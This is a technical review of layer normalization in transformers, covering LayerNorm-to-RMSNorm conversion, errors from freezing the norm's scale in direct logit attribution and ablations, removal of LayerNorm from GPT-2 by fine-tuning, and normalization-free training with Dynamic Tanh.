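Jiang and colleagues proved that RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm in a pre-norm model without changing the model's function, provided the embeddings, output weights and output biases are centred. This exact conversion gives a clearer answer about function than the angles do. For example, suppose the stream (10, 4, 2, −4) is the sum of an embedding (6, 2, 1, −1) and one layer's output (4, 2, 1, −3). Their means are 2 and 1, so centring them gives (4, 0, −1, −3) and (3, 1, 0, −4). Their sum is (7, 1, −1, −7), the original stream minus its mean of 3. RMSNorm divides this by 5 to give (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4), which is also what LayerNorm gives for the original stream. The next layer therefore receives the same input as before and outputs the same vector minus its mean, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

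In image models, the conversion must include every vector that starts out in the stream. *GLF-Q* therefore also centres the position embeddings and the class token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image.

The conversion applies to GPT-2 XL despite its unusual mean. It removes the mean, which accounts for 4 percent of the residual stream's squared length, and leaves every output unchanged up to rounding.

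The conversion also leaves one coordinate redundant. In a zero-mean vector, the last entry is minus the sum of the others, so (7, 1, −1) is enough to recover (7, 1, −1, −7). Jiang and colleagues use this to build an equivalent model that stores one number fewer per token. Their compressed norm has to reconstruct the missing entry to compute the scale. Describing the zero-mean vectors with d − 1 perpendicular coordinates would avoid this step, because a vector's length is the same in those coordinates. Ordinary RMSNorm would then work, after adjusting ε and a constant factor. An RMSNorm model with a 767-dimensional stream could therefore compute exactly what GPT-2 Small computes with 768. The same steps in reverse turn any RMSNorm model into a LayerNorm model with one more dimension.

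Mean subtraction thus leaves a pre-norm transformer with one fewer usable dimension and doesn't let it compute anything new. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo et al., 2026) finds the same difference of one in much simpler networks. It considers a network with a single hidden layer of N neurons and inserts a norm next to the activation function. Under suitable conditions, the new network can approximate the original as closely as desired with N + 1 neurons if the norm is RMSNorm, or N + 2 if it is LayerNorm. In the worst case, no smaller number is enough. With RMSNorm, the extra neuron holds a large constant that keeps the scale nearly fixed, much as a steady outlier dimension would. LayerNorm needs two extra neurons whose values cancel in the mean.

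Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm in a trained model may still not work without changing the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the next matrices would then receive the all-ones component that LayerNorm used to remove. Their weights for that component could have almost any values, because they never received it during training.

RMSNorm models are also sensitive to adding the same constant to every weight of a matrix, which shifts all the matrix's outputs by the same amount. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, a later LayerNorm would remove the shift, but RMSNorm doesn't. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (Aizpurua, Singh and Orús, 2026) suggests that this is why early layers of RMSNorm models tolerate altered weights poorly.

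Their experiments don't isolate this cause. In a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, they shifted all the weights of one MLP matrix in the tenth layer by about half a standard deviation. Perplexity rose only from 9.08 to 9.13. That matrix's output goes to an activation function rather than the residual stream, so a LayerNorm could not have removed the shift directly. All four of their models use RMSNorm, so they had no LayerNorm model for comparison.

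### Whether it makes training easier

Two models that can compute the same functions may still learn at different speeds, as the majority task suggests. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) shows that the mean across a layer is zero at initialization, so LayerNorm is equivalent to RMSNorm then. Any advantage of subtracting the mean must therefore develop during training.

Zhang and Sennrich found no such advantage in a recurrent translation model. With RMSNorm, the mean was more stable than in a model without normalization, even though RMSNorm doesn't control it. They also started training with weights centred on 0.2 instead of zero, where one might expect subtracting the mean to help. Training became very unstable with LayerNorm and was more stable with RMSNorm, but both did worse than with ordinary starting weights.

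Guo and colleagues found some evidence that subtracting the mean does matter. In plain MLP networks that classify small images, LayerNorm kept the length of the last layer's input within a narrower range during training than RMSNorm did. They then compared LayerNorm, ordinary RMSNorm and RMSNorm with centred weights in transformers. On a small translation dataset, ordinary RMSNorm fell behind the other two after the first 100 passes through the data. In text classification, it also did worse than both during training, averaged over five seeds.

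Two further comparisons are harder to interpret.

| Test | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm with centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | 57.27% | 57.08% | 57.77% |
| Fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter language model, test loss | 0.2553 | 0.2526 | 0.2430 |

Guo and colleagues prove that RMSNorm with centred weights trains exactly like LayerNorm unless something such as dropout interferes. Yet in both tests, LayerNorm's result is closer to that of ordinary RMSNorm than to that of RMSNorm with centred weights. Chance or dropout therefore seems to affect these results more than mean subtraction does. In the language model, ordinary RMSNorm even had a slightly lower loss than LayerNorm.

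In a pre-norm transformer, mean subtraction doesn't centre the inputs to the MLP's activation function, because LayerNorm comes before the MLP's first matrix. Training can bias these inputs towards negative values. *Bug or Feature²* shows that activation functions with mostly positive outputs push the weights after them in a negative direction early in training. As a result, typically 60 to 80 percent of the inputs to the activation functions were negative in the networks tested, including transformers. The one exception was an image network with batch normalization, which centres each neuron's input just before the activation function.

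The evidence on whether mean subtraction helps in training large language models is indirect. Gupta and colleagues cite the strong results of the Llama models, which omit it, as a sign that dropping it does no harm. Those results show that training at scale can succeed without mean subtraction, but the Llama models also differ from older LayerNorm models in size and training data, so mean subtraction could still have a small benefit. Training the same large model with and without it, over several seeds and with the learning rate tuned separately for each version, would measure any benefit.

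## How wrong is a frozen scale?

A frozen scale is accurate for small writes at right angles to the residual stream, but researchers also make larger changes, such as removing a whole attention head.

### Direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues measured the error when a component's output passes through only the final norm and the unembedding matrix to reach the logits. They computed an attention head's contribution to a logit in two ways.

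- **Direct logit attribution** divides the head's output by the recorded scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The scale stays frozen.
- **The direct effect** is the model's logit minus the logit it would get if the head's output were missing from the final residual stream. The norm recomputes its scale for the shortened stream.

Both calculations leave the outputs of all other components unchanged, so they differ only in whether the scale is frozen or recomputed. Some researchers, including Stolfo and colleagues, use "direct effect" for the frozen-scale quantity. Below, "attribution" means the frozen-scale quantity, and "direct effect" means the quantity with a recomputed scale.

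Baroni and colleagues compared the two for every head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the actual next token. They divided the average size of the error by the average size of the direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% | 39–75% |
| Fine-tuned until LayerNorm was gone | 0% | 0% |

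The 49 percent is the important result. The first two intervals overlap widely, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have changed the error. The zero follows from algebra, because the two formulas are identical when the denominator is constant.

This figure is the average error divided by the average effect. Baroni and colleagues averaged the two separately because they found no consistent proportion between them, so an individual estimate can be off by more or less than half. The averages cover every head on every token, including the many cases where a head contributes almost nothing.

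Some of the error may not affect the model's probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Researchers often subtract the average logit first to remove such shifts, but the formula for the direct effect in this test doesn't include that step. Unless the unembedding matrix was already centred, a change in scale could shift all the logits together, and the test would count the shift as error.

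### How the norm hides an ablation

Researchers first noticed a related discrepancy when ablating model components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. For most layers and prompts, the top token's logit changed less than the layer's attribution predicted. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. This kind of compensation is now called self-repair.

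In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair that no later layer could explain. In Pythia 1B, the attention and MLP parts of a layer read the same input, so only the final norm and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. Ablating some last-layer heads still changed the logit less than expected from their attribution.

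The reason is that removing a head usually shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller scale enlarges everything that remains. To derive the size of this effect, let r be the final stream, S its scale, and u the direction that the unembedding matrix reads for the correct token. With the gain merged into u and the bias left out, the logit is r·u/S. If an ablation changes the head's output by Δh and the scale to S′, the new logit is

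(r·u + Δh·u) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔA)

where ΔA = Δh·u/S is the change in the head's attribution. Subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔA

With a frozen scale, S/S′ is 1 and only ΔA remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's attribution is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the 0.5 predicted with a frozen scale.

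For a positive logit, the formula implies that removing a head lowers the logit only if the head's percentage share of the logit is larger than the percentage drop in the scale. In the example, the head supplies 3.3 percent of the logit and the scale falls by 2.0 percent. If the head's attribution were below 0.29, removing it would raise the correct token's logit, making a helpful head look harmful. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia 160M.

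The logits are centred, so a logit of 15 is 15 above the vocabulary average. To compare two tokens, the formula uses the gap between their logits instead of a single logit. A ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 by 0.2 before the head's own contribution is subtracted.

### Which ablations change the scale most

The ratio depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda measured it for a last-layer head in Pythia 160M that they chose because it shows the effect well. They used the 2 percent of a million tokens on which the head's attribution was highest.

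| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Tokens with S/S′ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | its output on a different text | 90.66% |
| Mean | its average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | a vector of zeros | 100% |

Geometry explains most of this pattern. Suppose a head's output is a fifth as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. Zeroing the output shortens the stream and gives a ratio of 1.02. Replacing it with an unrelated vector of the same length restores the stream's length, so the ratio is 1. If the original output instead has a cosine of 0.1 with the rest of the stream, the ratios are 1.04 for zeroing and 1.02 for resampling. Resampling therefore changes the scale mainly when the head's original output was partly aligned with the rest of the stream. This is likely on the tokens selected here, since the head strongly promotes the correct token and other components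 probably do too.

The effect varies between heads. In GPT-2 Small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts for one last-layer head, but for another, zeroing changed it much more than the other two did.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the norm may account for 30 percent of self-repair. They summed the changes in the contributions of later heads and MLP layers and credited the rest of the self-repair to the norm. This remainder was sometimes extreme as a share of the head's attribution, so they capped the share between 0 and 100 percent on each token before averaging.

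The paper describes the result as a rough indication. It is hard to interpret because the paper gives the 30 percent both as a share of self-repair and as a share of the head's attribution, which are different quantities. The cap also hides negative values. If the remainder were always much larger than the attribution but negative half the time, the capped average would be 50 percent even if the norm repaired nothing on average.

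### Smaller estimates from a known circuit

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the norm's share of the repair without a cap. They used John-and-Mary prompts and tracked the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Zeroing the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to this difference triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally lower the correct name's logit and now lowered it less. Another 0.51 came from all the other heads and MLP layers, which leaves about 0.14, or 14 percent, for the norm. The norm's contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, however many heads they removed.

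They also tested six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, removing heads that contributed about 0.8 logits in each model. The norm restored 0.009 to 0.120 logits, or 3 to 18 percent of the total repair.

The choice of measure may explain much of the difference from the 30 percent estimate. The norm multiplies whatever the researcher measures, so a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.08 to a gap of 4. In the Pythia models, the gap between the two names was only 4 to 5 logits. The reported figures imply that the scale fell by roughly 0.3 to 3 percent, so a ratio of 1.02 is within the normal range here too.

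Most self-repair therefore seems to come from other components. McGrath and colleagues found that one later attention layer grew in importance while the others hardly changed. A smaller final scale would have enlarged every layer's contribution by the same factor.

In GPT-2 Small, freezing the LayerNorm scales made self-repair easier to study. *Conditional Co-Ablation* identifies backup heads by how much more their removal matters after the main heads are removed. With frozen scales, its score for ranking eight known backup heads above the others rose from 0.941 to 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Without freezing, rescaling also raised the apparent importance of heads that weren't backups.

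Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair is not a special response to damage. In four models, they found that 68 of 81 downstream directions responded linearly to the removed signal, with a slope already present in the intact model. Similarly, the norm contributes to self-repair through the same division the model performs before an ablation. Rushing and Nanda also regard the norm's part as a side effect of how ablations change the length of the residual stream.

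### Why removing LayerNorm didn't help attribution patching

In the 480-prompt test described earlier, Baroni and colleagues found attribution patching no more accurate in a model without LayerNorm than in a control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm. This may be surprising, because freezing the scale causes an average error of 49 percent in direct logit attribution, which is also a linear method.

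The two results are compatible because the methods cover different parts of the model. Direct logit attribution involves only the final norm, so removing that norm's division removes the entire error. Attribution patching at an early layer also has to approximate all the attention and MLP layers that follow, which remain nonlinear.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such nonlinearity. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with the value 1 and gives none to a third token with the value 0. Lowering the score of just one of the first two tokens shifts attention to the other, and the output is still 1. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, although lowering both far enough would change the output. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this in every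 input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify other sources of error, none of which requires LayerNorm. An attention weight close to 1 hardly responds to small changes, so its gradient may be tiny even if a large change would matter. Neurons can saturate in the same way. Effects that travel along different paths can also cancel in the gradient.

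The comparison shows that removing LayerNorm isn't enough to make attribution patching accurate. It doesn't prove that LayerNorm causes no error in the original model, because fine-tuning may have made the other nonlinear parts harder to approximate, which could offset the benefit of removing the division.

### Freezing the scale in gradients

Holding the scale constant while computing gradients can still help identify which input tokens matter. Edin and colleagues combined this step with two other corrections. One of their measures is how far the model's prediction drops when they remove the tokens rated most important. Without the frozen scale, this drop shrank from 0.69 to 0.36 for a Llama model with one billion parameters on yes-or-no reading questions. Across four of the five models tested, it shrank in 22 of 24 comparisons. For the fifth, Qwen 2.5 3B, it grew on five of six datasets.

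These attributions compare each token's embedding with that of a blank token, so they estimate the effect of replacing a whole vector, which the norm's derivative approximates poorly. In a toy model that only divides a vector by its length, Kramár and colleagues found that freezing the scale is generally more accurate when the old and new vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, while the derivative is usually better when they are close together. They didn't test this in a language model, but they expect freezing to be unhelpful for most single heads and neurons, because their outputs are small compared with the residual stream.

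### When freezing is safe

For direct logit attribution, the error depends on how much the scale changes and on the size of the logit or gap being measured. The table applies the formula to four cases of removing a component.

| Attribution | Logit or gap before removal | S/S′ | Actual drop | Error of the frozen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.02 | 0.21 | 138% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.005 | 0.43 | 17% |
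| 0.5 | 4 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 16% |
| 3 | 15 | 1.02 | 2.76 | 9% |

Freezing the scale is therefore reasonably safe if the component's output has a small norm and is nearly orthogonal to the rest of the stream. It is also safe if the researcher compares two tokens with similar logits, or if the component contributes a much larger share of the logit than of the stream's norm.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) read the outputs of three important MLP neurons directly through the unembedding matrix, then checked the results by ablating the neurons' direct paths to the logits. The two methods differed only in the size of the effects. A frozen scale can evidently show which tokens a single neuron favours in a narrow task.

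Freezing the scale is riskier when comparing heads, because removing each head changes the scale by a different amount. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that the final norm rescales all heads by about the same factor at a given step, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking. That is true of the recorded scale, but ranking heads by direct effect can give a different order. The head in the table's first row has an attribution of 0.5 and a direct effect of 0.21. A second head, whose removal doesn't change the scale, has an attribution of 0.4 and a direct effect of 0.4. Freezing the scale therefore ranks the first head above the second, even though its direct effect is smaller.

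A frozen scale is least reliable for entropy neurons, which act mainly by changing the scale, and for large groups of heads, whose small effects on the scale add up. Freezing the scale is also risky when you zero a component whose output vector has a large norm.

At the final norm, researchers can avoid the approximation by subtracting the component from the stored residual stream and recomputing the scale, which gives the exact direct effect without running the model again. At earlier norms, a change in scale alters the input to every later layer, so an exact answer requires a new run.

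Even then, a researcher may want to freeze the scale. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the norm during an ablation, to keep the model closer to its normal operation. An ablation with frozen scales measures what the ablated component and the components that respond to it contribute, without the general rescaling. A researcher who wants to know what the model would output without the component has to let the norms recompute their scales.

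## What changes when LayerNorm is taken out

A frozen scale lasts only for one experiment on one text. Removing LayerNorm permanently replaces the scale with one constant for every token in every text. If the model still predicts text well, the division may seem to have been unnecessary.

### Replacing the scale with a constant

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation from GPT-2 Small. This looked promising because earlier measurements had found that the standard deviation varies little between texts, except at the first token and at the marker that separates documents. The rest of LayerNorm could stay because it is linear apart from the bias.

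The model does not work if the constants replace the scales without fine-tuning. Replacing all the scales at once and then fine-tuning also fails. The loss either stayed far above 20 or became NaN, whereas giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of 10.8.

Heimersheim therefore replaced one division at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 after a replacement, but then recovered. The whole process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

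In GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, the first token's vector reaches a length of about 3,600, roughly ten times that of ordinary tokens, so its scale is about 112. Dividing it by 12, a constant that would suit the other tokens, leaves it more than nine times too long for the next layer. Heimersheim therefore gave first tokens and document markers a separate constant and removed it near the end of fine-tuning.

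The value path in attention was more sensitive to removing LayerNorm than the query and key path, so Heimersheim removed it from each separately. Document markers needed their own constant only on the value path. One likely reason is that attention weights always sum to one. Keys of the wrong length can at worst direct all of a head's attention to the wrong token, but a value vector nine times too long adds nine times too much to the head's output. Since many heads attend heavily to the first token, the error would spread to most of the text.

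Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2:

1. Fine-tune briefly with every norm in place.
2. Replace the scale before the first MLP layer with its current average over many tokens. Fine-tune for a few steps, then do the same for the next MLP layer, and so on to the last.
3. Repeat this for the queries and keys of each attention layer, then for the values.
4. Replace the scale in the final norm and continue fine-tuning.

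GPT-2 XL needed 145 replacements, four to six steps apart, in a run of 800 steps and about 410 million tokens.

They also added a penalty on uneven norms to the training loss:

penalty = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is a token's scale at the final norm, and σ̂ is the average scale of the ordinary tokens. First tokens and document markers count toward the penalty but not toward σ̂, so training pulls their scales toward those of the ordinary tokens. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but failed for larger models. Even with the penalty, gradients sometimes exploded, most often while the value norms were being removed.

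### What removal costs on ordinary text

Baroni and colleagues compared each LN-free model with the original and with a control fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact. They tested all three on held-out OpenWebText and on a filtered version of the Pile, a more varied text collection.

| Model | Test text | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
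| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Small | Filtered Pile | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | OpenWebText | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Filtered Pile | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered Pile | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |
| GPT-2 XL | Filtered Pile | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

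The LN-free models have lower loss than the originals on OpenWebText, but only because fine-tuning adapted them to that dataset. The control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm kept, improved even more. On the filtered Pile, fine-tuning made the models worse whether or not they kept LayerNorm. For GPT-2 Large, the LN-free model's loss on the filtered Pile is 0.081 higher than the original's, and the control's is 0.073 higher.

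The control is therefore the better comparison. Relative to it, removing LayerNorm raised the loss on OpenWebText by 0.014 to 0.067, which is a 1.5 to 7 percent increase in perplexity. The increase is largest in the smallest model, but it doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger.

Whether this is small depends on what the model is for. Heimersheim estimated that the 0.05 increase in loss on the Pile in the first experiment is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. A developer would not accept the equivalent of losing a fifth of the parameters without some benefit in return, and Heimersheim doesn't expect production models to drop their normalization layers. The increase may be acceptable to a researcher who wants a simpler model to study.

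Longer fine-tuning left the gap between the models without LayerNorm and the controls about the same, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. They conclude that LayerNorm provides a small benefit that more fine-tuning can't replace.

### Fading out the norms together

The size of the gap also depends on how the norms are removed, which weakens that conclusion. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, faded out all the norms together instead of replacing them one by one. During the transition, each layer receives a mixture:

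g × (normalized vector) + (1 − g) × (vector multiplied by a constant)

The number g is the same for the whole model and falls smoothly from 1 to 0, over 75 steps in GPT-2 Small and 650 in GPT-2 XL. Removing all the norms together is therefore possible if the change is gradual.

The table compares the resulting losses on OpenWebText with those of Baroni and colleagues.

| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Removed one by one | All faded together | All but the final norm faded |
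|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

When all the norms fade out together, the gap disappears in GPT-2 Large but doubles in GPT-2 XL. The table has one run per entry, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the size of the gap after removal clearly depends on more than the model.

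Keeping the final norm lowered the loss by 0.010 to 0.017 in three of the four model sizes. Kanavalau and colleagues argue that this norm has a separate role during training. With the norm in place, lengthening the last vector doesn't change the logits, so the loss doesn't depend on the vector's length. Without it, lengthening the vector enlarges the logits and makes the prediction more confident.

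For one token, multiplying all the logits by 1 + s, with s small, changes the loss by about

s × (average logit, weighted by probability − logit of the right token)

In the entropy-neuron example, the three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0, and the average weighted by their probabilities is 3.70. If A comes next, making all the logits 1 percent larger lowers the loss by 0.003, and training pushes the vector to grow. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the right token has the highest logit. But if B comes next, the same change raises the loss by 0.017. When the model's probabilities are accurate, these effects cancel on average. Training therefore pushes steadily toward larger logits only when the model is less confident than its training data justify.

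The last vector's scale grew in small models trained from scratch without a final norm. A penalty that held this scale near a fixed target largely stopped the growth. Baroni and colleagues used a different penalty, which is zero whenever all tokens have the same scale, however large that scale is.

The fixed-target penalty makes it harder to tell from the last column of the table what the final norm contributes. Kanavalau and colleagues applied the penalty there too, and it discourages differences in the final scale between tokens. Entropy neurons work through those differences, so a model that kept its final norm may still have lost part of those neurons' effect.

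### Text unlike the fine-tuning data

The filtered Pile leaves out the text on which the LN-free models do worst. Baroni and colleagues removed every sequence containing a token that never occurs in their OpenWebText data. The most common of these tokens are tabs and double line breaks, so the filter excludes a good deal of ordinary source code and formatted text.

On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of LN-free GPT-2 XL is 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three sequences out of 10,000 cause almost all of this loss, which reaches up to 5 million on some of their tokens. One is a legal opinion with a page break, and the other two contain program code. The very high losses start at a page break, a tab or a line break. The median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

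A loss of 5 million means the correct token's logit was about 5 million below the highest. This can't happen with LayerNorm, which fixes the length of the final vector before the gain and so limits the size of every logit. When each layer divides by a constant instead, an unusually long vector stays long. Later layers may then add larger outputs to it, making it longer still. The extreme losses continue for many tokens in a row, so attention may be passing the disturbance on to later positions.

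GPT-2 Large had a milder version of the problem. Removing its norms raised its loss by 0.009 on the filtered Pile and 0.127 on the unfiltered one. GPT-2 Small did not follow the pattern, as its loss rose more on the filtered text (0.065) than on the unfiltered text (0.034).

The division may therefore be most useful on input that was rare in training, and an average over familiar text doesn't show that. But the failures can be avoided. When Kanavalau and colleagues faded out all the norms of GPT-2 XL, the loss on the Pile was 2.65, which is 0.18 above the control but far below 130. Adding some source code to the fine-tuning data might also have prevented the failures, since the LN-free model had never been trained on these tokens without its norms.

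### What changed inside the models

Baroni and colleagues examined GPT-2 Medium most closely.

| Measure in GPT-2 Medium | Original | LN-free |
|---|---|---|
| Peak length of the first token's vector | about 3,600 | 300–500 at every layer |
| Heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention | 55.3% | 45.3% |
| Average entropy of the predictions | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| Calibration error | about 0.019 | 0.034 |

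When LayerNorm was removed, the first token's vector lost its extreme length almost completely. In the models with LayerNorm, an attention layer near the start raises that length from about 500 to 3,600. The penalty on uneven norms discourages this increase, but the extreme length also disappeared in runs without the penalty. Dividing by a constant also discourages such a long vector, because every layer would receive it at full length.

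Most of the attention sinks remained. If extreme length made the first token a sink, reducing it to ordinary size should have eliminated the sinks. The heads must identify the first token some other way, as they do in models trained from scratch that have sinks but hardly any spikes. Baroni and colleagues compare the sink rate with the original model's, not the control's, so fine-tuning alone may account for some of the ten-point drop.

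The LN-free model is also more confident than its accuracy justifies. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, and it nearly doubled. (For the original model, the paper prints 0.0019, but the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 points to a misplaced zero.)

Entropy neurons act through the final norm and have no effect in the LN-free models, so their absence could explain why those models' predictions are sharper and worse. An experiment on GPT-2 Small supports this explanation for the sharpness but not for the worse predictions. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in the control, its entropy fell to about 2.785, the same as in the LN-free model, but its loss was still about 0.06 lower than the LN-free model's.

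Removing LayerNorm had much less effect on confidence in GPT-2 XL. The next table gives the results on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. A perfectly calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy, so the difference between the two roughly measures overconfidence.

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Difference | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
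| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| LN-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

By this measure, nearly all of the added overconfidence came from fine-tuning, which the control also underwent. The calibration error rose slightly with removal, from 0.022 to 0.025. The change in the largest LN-free model is small and its cause is less clear, although Baroni and colleagues describe all their LN-free models as significantly overconfident.

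Fine-tuning the model to work without LayerNorm leaves the weights of its entropy neurons mostly unchanged. The same neurons still have long output vectors and still write mostly into directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. But they relied on LayerNorm to regulate the model's confidence, so they no longer do so, even though their weights alone would suggest that they do.

### Whether a removable norm was doing anything

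In the abstract of their July 2025 preprint, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". For the ICLR 2026 version, they narrowed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and the abstract's conclusion to the claim that LayerNorm "is not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in these models". Both versions report the same increase in loss for GPT-2 XL.

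The experiments show that GPT-2's architecture can predict text about equally well without LayerNorm's division. But the LN-free model has different weights, so the original GPT-2 may still use the division.

Fine-tuning ran for 160 to 410 million tokens and could change every weight, so any computation that relied on LayerNorm's division could have moved to other parts of the model. GPT-2 Medium shows that at least some reorganization took place. Its first token's vector shrank to about a tenth of its former length, and most heads that had used that token as an attention sink still did.

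A function can also disappear without raising the average loss much. For example, losing the three strongest entropy neurons changes the original GPT-2 Medium's loss by only about 0.003. Removing LayerNorm raised that model's loss by 0.025 on OpenWebText, so it could have eliminated several mechanisms with effects of that size.

The collapse without fine-tuning doesn't show that the division computes something important. The weights that follow a norm were trained only on inputs of a standard length, so a first-token vector nine times too long could ruin the predictions even if the division only kept lengths in range.

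Heimersheim also concluded in 2024 that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour", because the model can adapt to constants so easily. But an ordinary model has no chance to adapt when its scale is frozen for analysis. The later finding that frozen-scale attributions in GPT-2 Small are off by about half on average shows how different the two situations are.

Removing LayerNorm shows that, on text like the fine-tuning data, the benefit that only its division can provide is at most a few hundredths in loss for models of this kind. The benefit may be smaller, since a better removal procedure could further reduce the loss increase, as in GPT-2 Large.

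Fine-tuning only some of the parameters would allow a stronger conclusion. Baroni and colleagues updated every weight and list methods that train only a small number of parameters as future work. If a model recovered after adjusting only its gains and biases, it would have had little capacity to rebuild a lost computation elsewhere, so the division probably never performed one. If recovery required changes throughout the MLP layers, that would suggest the division did perform such a computation, though the changes might still only be correcting lengths.

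### Training without normalization from the start

A model trained without normalization has no computation in a norm to move elsewhere. Such models can therefore be used to test whether training needs normalization, a question that removing the norm after training doesn't answer.

Jiachen Zhu and colleagues proposed the best-known substitute, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), in *Transformers without Normalization* (2025). It replaces the norm with

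DyT(x) = g ⊙ tanh(αx) + b

where α is learned and tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. Take the vector (10, 4, 2, −4) and α = 0.2. Without the gain and bias, DyT gives (0.96, 0.66, 0.38, −0.66). If the first coordinate rises from 10 to 110, the output becomes (1.00, 0.66, 0.38, −0.66), and the other three coordinates don't change. RMSNorm would shrink them to about a tenth of their former size.

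Kanavalau and colleagues report that DyT performed competitively in several transformer settings. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (December 2025), Mingzhi Chen and colleagues looked for better functions of the same type and proposed one called Derf.

Two groups have since tested DyT in language models with billions of parameters and got very different results. Qiu and colleagues compared it with RMSNorm in their two-billion-parameter models.

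| Model | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with DyT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1.964 | 2.216 | 0.252 |
| Gated attention | 1.957 | 2.041 | 0.084 |
| Gated attention and a gate after each norm or DyT | 1.951 | 1.969 | 0.018 |

A gap of 0.252 means 29 percent higher perplexity, a far larger increase than removing LayerNorm caused in any GPT-2 model on OpenWebText. But in the seven-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained, perplexity was about 10 with either RMSNorm or DyT. An increase as large as the one in the first row of the table would have brought it to about 13 with DyT.

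The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a likely reason for the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained the RMSNorm models at 0.0043, but DyT with ordinary attention diverged at that rate. Of the four rates they tried between 0.0005 and 0.004, it converged only at the lowest, which is less than an eighth of the RMSNorm models' rate. A model that takes much smaller steps learns less from the same number of tokens, so part of the 0.252 may come from slower training. Training the RMSNorm model at 0.0005 as well would separate this effect from that of lacking a norm.

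Both ways of comparing are legitimate, but a comparison at each design's best learning rate includes normalization's ability to keep training stable at high rates, while a comparison at a rate that DyT can tolerate mostly leaves that benefit out. The two results would be compatible if Sun and colleagues trained their RMSNorm model at a rate that also suited DyT.

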